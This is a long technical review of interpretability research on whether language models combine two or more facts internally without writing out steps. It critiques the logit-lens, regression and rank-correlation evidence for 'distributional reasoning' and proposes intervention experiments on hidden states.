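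The first hop may also be part of the problem. The researchers could read the intermediate answer from Mistral 7B with Patchscopes more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored about 6 percent when told to work out the year silently.

For one model, OLMo 7B, the researchers could search the training text and track the model through 557 saved versions. They found 110 questions where the subject and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence, the model knew both facts needed for the answer at some point, and it did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts. One question asked for the national anthem of the country where the Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located, which is the Philippines. Direct association does not explain this order, but the low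 success rate also suggests that a model of this size rarely combines facts when the subject and answer have not appeared together in training.

### Shortcuts inside the model

If direct association is a separate process, it should look different inside the model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, compared two groups of questions. They classed a question as a shortcut if the model could still answer it with the subject or one of the relations hidden. They classed it as latent reasoning if the model could not do this, the question had a single possible answer, and the model reached the expected intermediate answer when it wrote out its steps. For Llama 2 7B, 1,878 of 4,728 questions were shortcuts, only 328 were latent reasoning, and the rest were neither.

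They then used the logit lens to read the 1,000 most probable tokens at the subject's last token, and measured how many also appeared in Wikipedia text about the subject, the intermediate answer and the final answer. For Llama 2 7B, the shares were:

| Questions | About the subject | About the intermediate answer | About the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent reasoning | 53% | 58% | 38% |
| Shortcut | 48% | 5% | 35% |

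The intermediate answer is almost absent in the shortcut group, as direct association predicts. The size of the gap is a little surprising, because text about a country and text about its capital should share many words.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model so that subjects and final answers appeared together more often. On the latent reasoning questions, the share of words about the intermediate answer fell from 58 to 27 percent, while the share about the final answer hardly changed. This suggests that a model can stop forming an intermediate answer once it has learned a direct link between the subject and the final answer.

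Yang, Sun and colleagues turned these readings into a classifier:

$$\text{ARR} = \log\frac{\text{AR(intermediate)}}{\text{AR(final)}}$$

AR is the share of matching words. The classifier labels a question as latent reasoning if AR is above zero and as a shortcut otherwise. In Llama 2 7B, it agreed with the original labels for 90 percent of shortcut questions and 88 percent of latent ones. But the researchers made those labels themselves, using behavioral tests that can conclude the model guessed an answer when it merely could have, and they acknowledge that they have not rigorously verified the measure.

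In the latent reasoning group, lowering the scores of words related to the intermediate answer made the final answer less probable, so the intermediate answer seems to matter in these cases. The same change should have no effect on shortcut questions, and showing this would have made the division between the two groups much more convincing.

### Teaching a model two separate facts

Using invented facts rules out links from earlier training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 two-fact chains such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the chains, training also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, training included only the single facts, in separate documents.

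The models learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately where Russ's spouse was born. In the two open models, the right city was no more probable than one picked at random from the other answers.

Under the single-retrieval account, the models might have failed because they stored the two facts in the wrong order of layers. But if that were the only problem, and the facts were spread evenly through the layers, about half of the chains should have worked by chance. Balesni and colleagues tried forcing the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but the model still failed. Training it to represent the spouse at the right point in the question did not help either.

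Llama 3 8B did succeed on some questions when the two facts appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues suggest that seeing "Russ" and "Showing" together lets the model predict one directly from the other. If so, the model formed a direct association in a controlled experiment. When facts about ten other couples separated the two facts, accuracy fell to chance, although the right answer remained more probable than a random one. The model also succeeded on some questions when both facts were in the prompt, where it could read them instead of recalling them.

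The results so far favour direct association, but the paper's last experiment contradicts the strongest form of that view. In this experiment, only the first fact was invented, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. The model had already learned the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala. No text had ever connected Hassan-Virtanen with Odersky, yet Llama 3 8B answered about 20 percent of such two-hop questions correctly across 17 sets of facts. It could recall about 65 percent of the second facts, so its score was a little under a third of the highest it could have reached by combining the two facts.

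Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failures come from the form of the intermediate answer. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, and this representation may not work as the input to another lookup. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* supports this with a version of the half-invented test. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B answered 17 percent of the questions correctly. Adding a training term that made the description of the intermediate answer resemble the model's normal representation of it raised the figure to 49 percent, without any two-hop questions in training. The model answered 67 percent correctly when the question named the intermediate answer. Much of the original failure therefore came from how the model had stored the new fact rather than from an inability to take two steps.

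### Results from newer models

Newer models also do better on real facts. Ryan Greenblatt, who tested Claude Opus 4.5 on chains of facts supplied in tables, also tested models on facts they had to recall. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions without writing out any steps. Correct answers to three-hop questions are harder to explain by direct links, because training text is less likely to mention the two ends of a longer chain together.

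Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) report similar figures in *ImplicitHop* for large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. With reasoning switched off, these models correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions when they knew every fact involved, and at most 12 percent of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, they answered every two-hop question correctly, so the difficult part is recalling the facts and combining them in one pass.

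Detkov and colleagues excluded chains in which Wikidata directly linked two non-adjacent items. This filter is weaker than the one for SOCRATES. One of their examples is the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and a page about the film could easily mention when Steven Spielberg was born.

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, however, the much smaller Llama 3 8B correctly answered 41 percent of four-hop questions when it knew all the facts. The two question sets differ in other ways, but the large gap between the four-hop results suggests that many of Llama's correct answers came from direct links. The gap also fits the idea that direct recall matters more in longer chains.

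### A common cause for countries and capitals

The more serious challenge to the distributional reasoning hypothesis is that direct association could produce the same correlations. The name of a celebrity born in France may be a common cause that activates both a set of countries (France, Belgium and Italy) and their capitals (Paris, Brussels and Rome) to different degrees, without the countries having any effect on the capitals.

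Let *s* stand for what the model represents about the person, and let two separate matrices, *U* and *V*, turn it into activations of countries and capitals:

$$\vec{A1} = U\vec{s} \qquad \vec{A2} = V\vec{s} \qquad \text{if } V = QU, \text{ then } \vec{A2} = Q\,\vec{A1}$$

The condition *V* = *QU* means that a person's tie to each capital follows from their ties to countries. This is plausible because texts that connect someone with France also tend to mention Paris. A regression would then find a matrix *Q* that also works for new celebrities. But the model would never have multiplied by *Q*, and removing France from its hidden states would leave Paris unchanged.

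Direct association easily explains both the good linear fits for real celebrities and the matching order of countries and capitals. If someone's ties to France are stronger than their ties to Belgium, their ties to Paris will probably be stronger than their ties to Brussels.

There is also plenty of opportunity for such links in their data. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* checked Compositional Celebrities, the dataset they used, against a large public collection of training text. For the 14 types of question about countries, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document in 84 percent of cases. Here are the rates for some of these types, beside the R² that Shalev and colleagues found in Llama 2 13B:

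| Second question | Celebrity and answer appear together | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100% | 0.59 |
| Latitude | 100% | 0.78 |
| Calling code | 97% | 0.86 |
| ISO code | 94% | 0.52 |
| Currency symbol | 76% | 0.78 |
| Russian name | 75% | 0.22 |
| Urdu name | 21% | 0.46 |

If stored links between celebrities and answers produced the linear fit, the fit should be weakest where the two rarely appear together. But Urdu names appear with the celebrity far less often than Russian names do, and their fit is better in all four models. These co-occurrence rates are only a rough guide, because a short number such as a latitude can appear in a long document by chance, and the models were trained on different text.

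Compositional Celebrities also has three types of question in which the intermediate answer is the celebrity's year of birth, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature that year. Shalev and colleagues left these out, so their results provide little evidence about how models answer them. The SOCRATES scores suggest that models rarely combine facts on this kind of question.

Direct association explains the timing less well, because the countries become active in earlier layers than the final answers. A common cause could activate the two sets at different depths, but direct association doesn't explain why the countries would come first.

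The results for invented people are even harder to explain, because the matrices fitted on celebrities partly worked for them too. The model has no stored links for these people, so the common cause would have to be the name itself.

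## What the correlations can and cannot show

Shalev and colleagues rely mainly on two statistics, the R² of their regressions and the rank correlation between countries and final answers. If a model that retrieves a single country would produce the same numbers, we can't use them to tell whether a model retrieves one country or considers many at once.

There seems to be no published critique of these statistics. *Opening the Black Box* reviews how models combine facts in one pass but does not discuss distributional reasoning in that review. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 paper without assessing its statistics, although it criticizes the common practice of reading intermediate answers with a lens. Most of the objections below, and all of the worked examples, therefore come from working through the method.

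### One country per person

Suppose a model retrieves exactly one country for each person and leaves every other country at zero. The retrieved country then raises the first digit of its own calling code (33 for France, 81 for Japan, 55 for Brazil) and no other digit:

| Person born in | France | Japan | Brazil | Digit 3 | Digit 8 | Digit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
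| Japan | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A regression can predict every digit here. It gives France a coefficient of 1 for the digit 3, does the same for the other two country-digit pairs, and sets every other coefficient to zero. It makes no errors, so R² is 1. The same coefficients would work for a thousand more people born in these countries, including people held back for testing, so the perfect fit isn't just a result of having only three rows. The regression fits this well even though the language model in this example has no rival candidates.

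R² is high because the people come from different countries. If *y* is the logit of one final answer and *c* is the top country, the variance of *y* across people has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(y) = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid c]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(y \mid c)\big]$$

Part of the variance comes from differences between people with different top countries, and the rest comes from differences among people who share a top country. Both the single-fact and many-candidates accounts predict that the countries' activations will explain the first part. If that part makes up 86 percent of the variance for calling codes in Llama 2 13B, it could account for the published R² of 0.86 without any contribution from other candidate countries. Shalev and colleagues do not report how the variance divides between the two parts.

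The R² values also cover answers that are almost never right. Few of the roughly 470 people behind each value can come from Estonia, so most of the variation in the logit for "Tallinn" must come from people born elsewhere. That variation could come from many candidate countries at once, as in distributional reasoning, but the top country alone could also explain it if retrieving Finland raises the logit slightly and retrieving Brazil does not.

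The experiment did test distributional reasoning, since a low R² would have counted against it. But single retrieval would also produce a high R², so the result does not favor one hypothesis over the other.

### Holding the top country fixed

A better test would compare only people with the same top country. Among people whose most active country is France, Germany will be more active for some than for others. If Germany contributes to the answer, "Berlin" should have a higher logit when Germany is more active. If the model uses only France, Germany's activation should not help predict that logit.

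The regression would also have to include France's own activation. When France is weaker, Germany may be stronger and Paris less dominant, so Germany and Berlin could be correlated even if only France affects the answer. Capitals would also work better than calling codes, because the codes for Spain (34), Italy (39) and Belgium (32) share their first digit with France's, so any effect those countries had would fall on the digit that France already raises.

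The celebrity data cover 470 people and 117 countries, or about four people per country, which is few for this purpose. Researchers could pool them by subtracting from each score its average among people with the same top country, then fitting one regression to the remainders. They could also collect several hundred French-born celebrities. An easier first step would be to repeat the original regression with every activation except the largest set to zero. If R² hardly fell, the smaller activations would be adding little to the regression's predictions.

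Even a clear positive result would not rule out direct association, since a French-born actor who often works in Germany may have stronger ties to both Germany and Berlin. But it would show that a single retrieved country is not enough to explain the pattern, which the published R² values do not show.

### An order that could fit anyone

The rank correlation seems to address this problem because it looks at ten countries instead of one. But because the researchers sort the countries within each prompt before averaging, the averaged list always runs from highest to lowest. The correlation therefore depends only on whether the average logit of the matching answers (each country's own capital or code) also falls from the first place to the tenth. This could happen because some countries are common in text, and so are their capitals. In the next example, the model retrieves Estonia for one person,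 and the other two countries stay at their usual levels:

| Country and capital | Usual score, country | Usual score, capital | Estonian person, country | Estonian person, capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Washington | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| France, Paris | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Estonia, Tallinn | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

For this person, the countries rank in the order Estonia, United States, France, and the capitals in the order Tallinn, Washington, Paris. The orders match perfectly, although neither the United States nor France had any effect on the capitals. The same would happen for a person from any country.

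R² avoids this weakness because it measures variation around each answer's own average, so a word that always scores high contributes nothing. But R² can't distinguish a distribution over several countries from a single country that varies from person to person. A model that retrieves only one country per person and generally scores common words higher could therefore do well on both statistics.

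Averaging also hides how weak the pattern may be for any one person. Suppose the matching answer's logit falls by 0.15 standard deviations from each place to the next, with independent noise in each prompt. In a single prompt, two neighbouring answers would be in the right order only 54 percent of the time, and the correlation over ten places would typically be about 0.4. In the average over 470 prompts, neighbours would be in the right order 99 percent of the time, so the correlation would be close to 1.

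Shalev and colleagues give a p-value below 0.001 for every correlation of 0.90 or more. The usual test for such values assumes that, if there were no link, every order of the ten answers would be equally likely. That assumption is doubtful here because the same country may be second for one person and third for another, which makes neighbouring averages similar.

Answers that several countries share cause another problem. If the model retrieves only France, the digit 3 rises, and Spain, Italy and Belgium all receive high matching scores because their calling codes also begin with 3. These countries are also likely to be active alongside France. The shared first digit could therefore produce the rank correlations for calling codes, which are some of the highest in the paper, without any contribution from rival countries. Shared answers can't explain the correlations for capitals, which reach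 0.99 in Llama 2 13B.

Three controls would help:

- Subtract each word's average activation over all people, for countries and final answers alike, before sorting. A country would then rank high only if it was unusually active for that person.
- Pair one person's countries with another person's final logits. If the correlation stayed close to 1, the match would have little to do with the person.
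- Calculate the correlation separately for each prompt, leaving out the top country, and only then average the results.

The first control could change the rankings a lot. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* examined a bias that the final step in GPT-2 adds to every word's score, which correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of word frequency. Removing this bias moved the correct answer's logit lens rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910. Llama and Mistral models don't have this bias term, but a component that all their hidden states share could have a similar effect.

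The published numbers give some reason to think common words are not the whole explanation. For internet domains, the rank correlation in Llama 2 7B is −0.85 halfway through the layers and 0.99 two-thirds of the way through. In Mistral 7B it goes from −0.72 to 0.99. A constant preference for the same countries could not cause this reversal. But the lens can favour different words at different layers, so the reversal is only weak evidence that the later match is specific to each person.

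### Predictors, prompts and first tokens

Shalev and colleagues also compared the countries with the final answers' own early logits, which for calling codes meant 117 predictors for the countries and nine for the answers. Having more predictors does not by itself inflate R², because they tested each regression on people left out of the fit. If anything, it puts the countries at a disadvantage. With about 370 people to fit and no penalty on large coefficients, 117 predictors would increase the expected squared error by nearly half, and nine by about 3 percent.

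The difficulty is how much of the hidden state each set can read. Every activation is a product of the hidden state *x* and one word's output vector *w*, so the regression's prediction for answer *j* is:

$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_i Q_{ji}\,(w_i \cdot x) = \Big(\sum_i Q_{ji}\,w_i\Big)\cdot x$$

Apart from the constant, the regression's prediction is a single projection of the hidden state onto a direction built from 117 word vectors. With nine words, the regression has far fewer directions to choose from. The hidden state in Llama 2 13B has 5,120 numbers, and 117 projections of it may capture something useful about the answer whichever words they come from. The missing control is a regression on 117 other words, such as animals or household objects. If these predicted the digits nearly as well, we could learn little about countries from the fit.

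For capitals, the two sets are closer in size and the comparison is fairer. But Shalev and colleagues report the comparison only as an average over all 14 question types, so it is unclear whether the countries do better for capitals.

Because some coordinates are negative, Shalev and colleagues ended the latitude and longitude prompts with either a space or a minus sign, depending on the correct country. The ending therefore reveals which hemisphere the country is in. It is also the last part of the prompt, so it could change both the active countries and the likely numbers. This difference between prompts may account for part of the R² for these questions, including the 0.78 for latitude in Llama 2 13B.

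Representing each name by a single token creates further overlap. Shalev and colleagues give "P" as the token for "Pound", but "Peso" can begin with the same token. In Russian, the names of India, Italy, Spain, Israel and Iran all start with И, so some of them may share a first token. Numbers are also affected, because Llama 2 splits them into single digits, whereas Llama 3 can treat up to three digits as one token. If Llama 3 is about to write "33" as one token, the logit for "3" measures a different continuation. This may partly explain why Llama 3's R² for calling codes is only 0.56.

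In the Spanish questions, the intermediate and final answers are sometimes the same word, because Argentina, Chile, Cuba and Portugal have the same names in English and Spanish. For these countries, the regression may be predicting a token's final logit from that token's own earlier logit, with no second hop. The rank correlations for Spanish names, which are above 0.9 in three of the four models, are therefore poor evidence for the hypothesis. The low R² values for the same questions are surprising, since this overlap should have raised them.

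### How well the lens reads middle layers

All of these statistics rely on the logit lens. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the lens is highly informative in the final third of a network but often gives gibberish in early layers. Shalev and colleagues' main results come from two-thirds of the way through the network, where the more reliable range begins, but their results from halfway through fall outside that range.

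The lens also has systematic errors. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the lens gives some words more probability than the last layer does, and that this bias can persist until the end of the network. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word is often the word the model has just read. A constant bias towards certain words would affect the rank correlation but not R².

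The tuned lens tries to correct these errors. It adjusts the hidden state at each layer *ℓ* before applying the output matrix, using a matrix *A* and a vector *b* that researchers fit on ordinary text:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p_{\text{final}} \,\Big\|\, \text{softmax}\big(W(A_\ell x^{\ell} + b_\ell)\big)\Big)$$

The KL divergence *D* measures how far the lens's prediction is from the model's final output. The vector *b* can remove a constant bias towards certain words, and *A* can translate a middle layer's representation of something into the last layer's, but neither can reproduce what a later MLP does. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that information scores low with both lenses if it only points towards the answer after passing through an MLP.

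The correction matters more in some tests than in others. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared the two lenses on several models. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, the tuned lens raised the score for detecting geography answers from 0.26 to 0.70. But the paper also used each lens to choose the layer where adding a vector to the hidden state would change the output most. The choice was the best or close to it for four of five kinds of task with the ordinary lens, but for only one with the tuned lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that switching lenses made little difference in a small exploratory check on 100 prompts.

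Replacing the ordinary lens with the tuned lens might hide the intermediate answers that researchers want to see. The tuned lens learns to predict the final output, which in a two-hop question is the capital or the digit, not the country. It would be more useful for comparing the countries' activations with the final answers' early logits. If the ordinary lens misses final answers that the middle layers already represent, that comparison makes the countries look more informative than they are.

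The Jacobian lens, which estimates the effect of a hidden state on later outputs, is another option. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens finds something significant inside models, but warns against reading too much into after-the-fact explanations. The lens may not suit small models. In the GPT-2 replication, it ranked the correct answer in the hundreds or thousands at most layers and in single digits only at the last one.

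Even a more accurate lens would not show whether the model uses the intermediate answer the lens finds. Ye and colleagues trained an eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts. Early in training, the model had memorized its training questions but could not combine facts to answer new ones. Even then, the logit lens found the right intermediate answer at layer 5 in 92.1 percent of cases. But moving the layer 5 hidden state into another question almost never produced the final answer that should follow from that intermediate answer.

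Later, the model could answer new questions if the first fact had also appeared in two-hop training questions, but it still failed if the fact had not. Even where it failed, the lens could already decode the intermediate answer 81.3 percent of the time, so a decodable intermediate answer does not guarantee a correct final answer. Success coincided with hidden states for the same intermediate answer becoming more alike across different facts. This small model had only one correct candidate to represent, but the same caution applies at least as much to a country ranked fifth among many candidates.

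### Similar words or several candidates

A weakly active country may not be a candidate. Words with related meanings often have similar output vectors, so the lens can show several of them even if the hidden state represents only one. Suppose the hidden state contains the vector for "France" and nothing else relevant, and that all the word vectors have the same length. If France has an activation of 10 and the cosine similarity between "France" and "Belgium" is 0.5, Belgium has an activation of 5. If the similarity between "France" and "Japan" is 0.1, Japan has an activation of 1.

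The same can happen with the final answers. A last hidden state that contains only "Paris" might give Brussels a score of 4 and Tokyo a score of 1. The countries would then rank France, Belgium, Japan and the capitals Paris, Brussels, Tokyo, even though the model retrieved only one country and one capital. This is more plausible because Peng and colleagues found that the linear link between cities and countries depends heavily on word vectors.

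Unlike a preference for common words, these echoes would differ between people. For someone born in Japan, the strongest might be South Korea and Seoul. Two of the controls, subtracting averages and exchanging people, would therefore not remove them. The test with a fixed top country should remove them, because France's activation determines the size of its echo in Belgium.

Researchers could also remove the echo directly. With *w*_F and *w*_B as the output vectors for France and Belgium, the part of Belgium's activation that France does not account for is:

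$$a_{B \mid F} = w_B \cdot x - \frac{w_B \cdot w_F}{w_F \cdot w_F}\,(w_F \cdot x)$$

In the example, this is 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, so Belgium's activation came entirely from its similarity to the leading country. If rival countries in a real model kept much of their activation after this subtraction, that similarity would not explain what remained.

Neither statistic measures cause and effect, so neither can show whether an echo affects later computation. A defender of distributional reasoning could reasonably argue that it may, because later layers receive the whole hidden state. An MLP that responds to the direction for "Belgium" would respond whether or not Belgium was ever a candidate for the birthplace in the model's computation.

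### How far the defence goes

Some of Shalev and colleagues' results make it less likely that the correlations are a mere artefact. The mean R² is above 0.5 in all four models, so the fit is unlikely to be an accident of one model. But three of the four are Llama models, and the researchers used the same measure, questions and regression each time, so a flaw in the method would affect every result. The rank correlations vary much more. Their negative values in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B support their use as a measure, because they show that the method doesn't produce a match automatically.

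The transfer to invented people is stronger evidence, because it can't come from fitting peculiarities of the new prompts. But it leaves open the objection from similar word vectors, which are the same whoever the question is about. It also doesn't rule out a single retrieved country, because the matrix from the example with France, Japan and Brazil would transfer perfectly to an invented person as long as the model guessed one country for each name.

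How much the guessed country varied therefore matters. Of the 100 invented names, 20 have the surname Garcia, Lopez, Perez, Ramirez or Sanchez, and almost all the others have surnames common in English-speaking countries. If the model guessed the United States for most of the larger group, the top country would vary much less than it did for celebrities. The R² of 0.61 for calling codes in Llama 2 13B would then be fairly good evidence that weaker candidates carry information about the answer.

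The difference between the two groups of names could produce some of this R², but probably not all of it. To produce an R² of 0.61 alone, the groups would have to differ by about three standard deviations on a typical digit. That is plausible for 1, 3 and 5, which begin the codes of the United States, Spain and Mexico, but less so for 7 or 9. However, the model could also have guessed different countries within a group, such as Britain for Finley Cooper and Australia for someone else, and single retrieval would explain that variation too. Recording the top country for each name would show whether single retrieval explains the R², and repeating the calculation without the 20 Spanish surnames would be a quick check.

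The questions about favorite fruits may be even better for the missing test. They cover 1,000 names, and the model probably doesn't rank a different fruit first for each one. If the same fruit came first for several hundred names, researchers could hold the top candidate fixed with far more data than four people per country. The published R² for the fruit's color might come largely from differences among names with the same top fruit. But if the top fruit alternates between banana and strawberry, a single retrieved fruit could explain most of the R². Shalev and colleagues don't report which fruit came first for each name.

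## Whether the weaker candidates affect the answer

Even the best of these controls would show only that a rival country's activation predicts the logit of its capital. To find out whether the rival affects the answer, researchers have to change the rival's activation. Shalev and colleagues zeroed whole positions in the prompt, and most other experiments removed or swapped the leading candidate, so neither kind of test isolates a rival's effect.

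### Changing one rival

Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country where an actor was born, and it answers "Paris". In the middle layers, France is the most active country and Belgium comes second. The decisive test of whether Belgium affects the output is to raise or lower Belgium in the hidden state, keep France fixed, and measure the final logit of "Brussels".

Adding the output vector for "Belgium" would not be enough, because it overlaps with the vector for "France". With vectors of length 1 and the similarity of 0.5 from the earlier example, adding four times Belgium's vector raises Belgium's activation by 4 but also raises France's by 2. The researcher therefore has to subtract the part of Belgium's vector that points towards France:

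$$d = w_B - \frac{w_B\cdot w_F}{w_F\cdot w_F}\,w_F \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha d$$

*h* is the hidden state, the two *w*'s are the output vectors and *α* sets the size of the push. Since *d* is at right angles to France's vector, the push leaves France's activation unchanged, apart from a slight rescaling when the model normalises the hidden state. In the example, an *α* of 4 raises Belgium's activation by 3, and a negative *α* lowers it.

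The four accounts make different predictions about "Brussels":

| Account | Belgium raised, still below France | Belgium raised above France | Belgium removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | No change | Becomes the answer | No change |
| Distributional reasoning | Rises | Rises further and probably becomes the answer | Falls |
| Broad recall, late selection | Rises in the middle layers, but selection may remove it | Depends on what the selection uses | Keeps any support from other sources |
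| Direct association | No change | No change | No change |

The prediction for broad recall is the least definite, because Liu and colleagues do not say how late selection treats rivals.

Checking only whether the top answer changes can miss the effect of a weaker candidate. Suppose France has a weight of 0.6 and Belgium 0.2. In a model that uses the weights as they are, the odds of Brussels against Paris are 1 to 3, and doubling Belgium's weight raises them to 2 to 3. In a model that first cubes the weights, the odds start at 1 to 27 and rise to 8 to 27. Both models still answer "Paris", although Belgium affects the odds in both. In a model that strictly uses one country, the odds would not change until Belgium overtook France. The experiment therefore needs to change the weaker candidate's weight by several amounts and record the odds each time.

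### What could go wrong

A large change to a hidden state can produce one that the model would never reach by itself, and the model's response may then reveal little about normal recall. One precaution is to strengthen the representation of Belgium only to levels that occur naturally, for example in prompts about French-born actors who often worked in Belgium. Another is to change the hidden state by the same amount in random directions and check that the score for Brussels stays the same.

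Removing the overlap with France leaves the overlap with the Netherlands and Luxembourg. If a push towards Belgium also raises the Netherlands, "Amsterdam" should rise too, so the researcher needs to measure that too. The output vectors may also be the wrong directions to push in, since middle layers can represent a country differently from the last layer. Averages of real hidden states for people from each country might work better.

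The push could also raise the logit for "Brussels" without any second hop. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the pushed vector is still part of the final state, which the output matrix converts to logits. If *d* has a dot product of 0.3 with the output vector for "Brussels", an *α* of 4 adds 1.2 to its logit and more than triples its odds, even if no later layer uses the pushed vector. Asking for the country's currency instead of its capital would test for this direct effect. The effect should be about the same size for both questions, so only the extra rise in the capital question counts as evidence of a second hop.

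A null result can also mislead, because later computation may undo the change. Merin saw this in Ouro 1.4B, a model that runs the same layers up to four times. Replacing the part of the hidden state that represents the answer digit after the third pass changed the output in 90 percent of pairs. Doing so after the second pass changed it in only 33 percent, because the later passes usually restored the original digit.

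### Copied, mixed, computed or used

Merin's study has the most careful controls of the existing tests. Most of its tasks are arithmetic. It separates four situations that a probe (a small classifier trained to read a value from hidden states) can confuse. For example, in a problem where someone has *a* stickers, gets *b* more and gives away *c*, the unwritten intermediate value is *a* + *b*.

- The hidden state may hold only copies of *a* and *b*, and the probe does the addition.
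- It may hold a generic mixture of the two numbers, from which a probe can read *a* − *b* about as well as *a* + *b*.
- The model may have computed the value. The sum should then stand out when the problem adds, and the difference when it subtracts.
- The model may also use the value, in which case replacing it changes the answer.

The study relies on minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token, so any difference between their later hidden states must come from that token. In Qwen2.5 7B, a probe built on such pairs read a digit copied from the question with 85 percent accuracy on average at the last token of the prompt. An ordinary probe reached only 13 to 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for chance. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a rival candidate is absent. Since the digit was copied from the question, a successful probe also doesn't show that the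 model computed the candidate.

To test whether the model uses a candidate value, Merin took the directions that represent it, removed any overlap with the copied input, and compared the effect of replacing only these directions with that of replacing random ones. One check on this method used the earlier question about the capital of a city's country, with 1,038 cities in 25 countries. Replacing the country's directions at the city's last token with those of another country produced the other country's capital in 79 percent of pairs. Replacing the whole hidden state did so in 85 percent, and replacing random directions never did.

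Replacing the whole hidden state at the last token of the prompt had almost no effect on the answer up to layer 20 of 28 in Qwen, even though the country could be read there in 92 to 100 percent of cases from layer 12 onwards. Shalev and colleagues took their main readings from the same token, at a depth equivalent to about layer 19 in Qwen. If their models work similarly, those models may not have used the countries measured there, even if a set of countries elsewhere in the prompt did affect the answer. However, the researchers' questions started from people and used a different kind of prompt.

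The arithmetic results transfer poorly to facts. When Qwen answered two-step sums without writing anything down, the numbers in the question still mattered up to about layer 22, and the intermediate sum did not appear to move from its own equation to the answer. But for cities, the country was already in place by layer 4. The controls do carry over, so a researcher who changes the representation of Belgium and sees no effect should first show that replacing the whole hidden state at the same place has an effect.

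The model also seems to represent a country in a similar way whether it infers the country from a city or from a person's name. When Merin inserted the hidden state of a person's name at the city's token, the model named the capital of that person's birth country in 63 to 70 percent of prompts. So the same directions might work for a rival test on celebrities.

### Inserting a second intermediate answer

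*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) comes closer to adding a rival candidate. The researchers gave Gemma 2 27B lists of pairs such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," so that the model had to work out the pattern and continue with Ottawa. They then ran a second prompt about another country and copied the last-token output of two attention heads in layer 24 from that run into the first.

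In one version, the second prompt paired universities with calling codes. After the copy, the capital of the second prompt's country became the top answer more than 40 percent of the time and reached the top ten at least 73 percent of the time. Without the copy, its rank was typically in the hundreds or thousands. The second prompt contained no request for a capital, so the heads probably did not carry the capital itself. They seem to carry the country, and later layers turn it into a capital.

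The cases in which the new capital reached the top ten without ranking first matter most for distributional reasoning, because they suggest that an intermediate answer can support its own final answer without replacing the leading candidate. But a word in tenth place may have very little probability, and the experiment did not hold the leading candidate fixed, since the copy also removed whatever the two heads had supplied about the original country.

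An inserted value can also compete with one that remains available in the prompt. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", followed by up to several hundred dots. The dots have no content, but they give the model more positions to compute in, and accuracy rose from 54 to about 72 percent. For 500 pairs of questions with different facts and the same added number, the researchers copied what attention reads from 100 dots in one run into the other run, leaving that run's question unchanged.

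The transplanted run's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place but became the output in only 13 percent of cases. This looks like the partial effect of a weaker candidate. However, both questions in a pair add the same number, so the dots could already hold the finished sum, and the transplant could have raised the answer's rank by moving that sum directly.

When a model answers a question wrong, strengthening the correct intermediate answer can test whether a weaker candidate affects the output. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) found, in 100 questions about capitals, that doubling the features for the correct state or country raised the probability of the correct answer and switching them off lowered it. This held for questions the model got wrong as well as those it got right. In any failures where the model favored another state, the correct state was a weaker candidate,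 and changing it affected the probability of its capital. But a model can also fail by finding the right state and then naming its largest city instead of its capital. Sorting the failures by which state was most active would show how many had the correct state as a weaker candidate.

Mixing two internal values can produce a single value between them instead of two candidates. In another part of the *Latent Concept Disentanglement* work, small models learned from examples to add a fixed number. The internal vectors for different numbers lay almost on a line, and moving along the line changed the number added roughly in proportion. A vector halfway between those for "add 2" and "add 6" should therefore make the model add about 4. There is no such midpoint between France and Belgium, so a graded effect on numbers is little evidence for a distribution over countries.

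### Guessing between chains in the prompt

Models sometimes split their answer between several candidates. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B both facts in the prompt, for example that A is the father of B and B is the father of C, and asked for A's grandchild. The model answered C. When the prompt also contained an irrelevant chain from D through E to F, the model split its answer about evenly between C and F.

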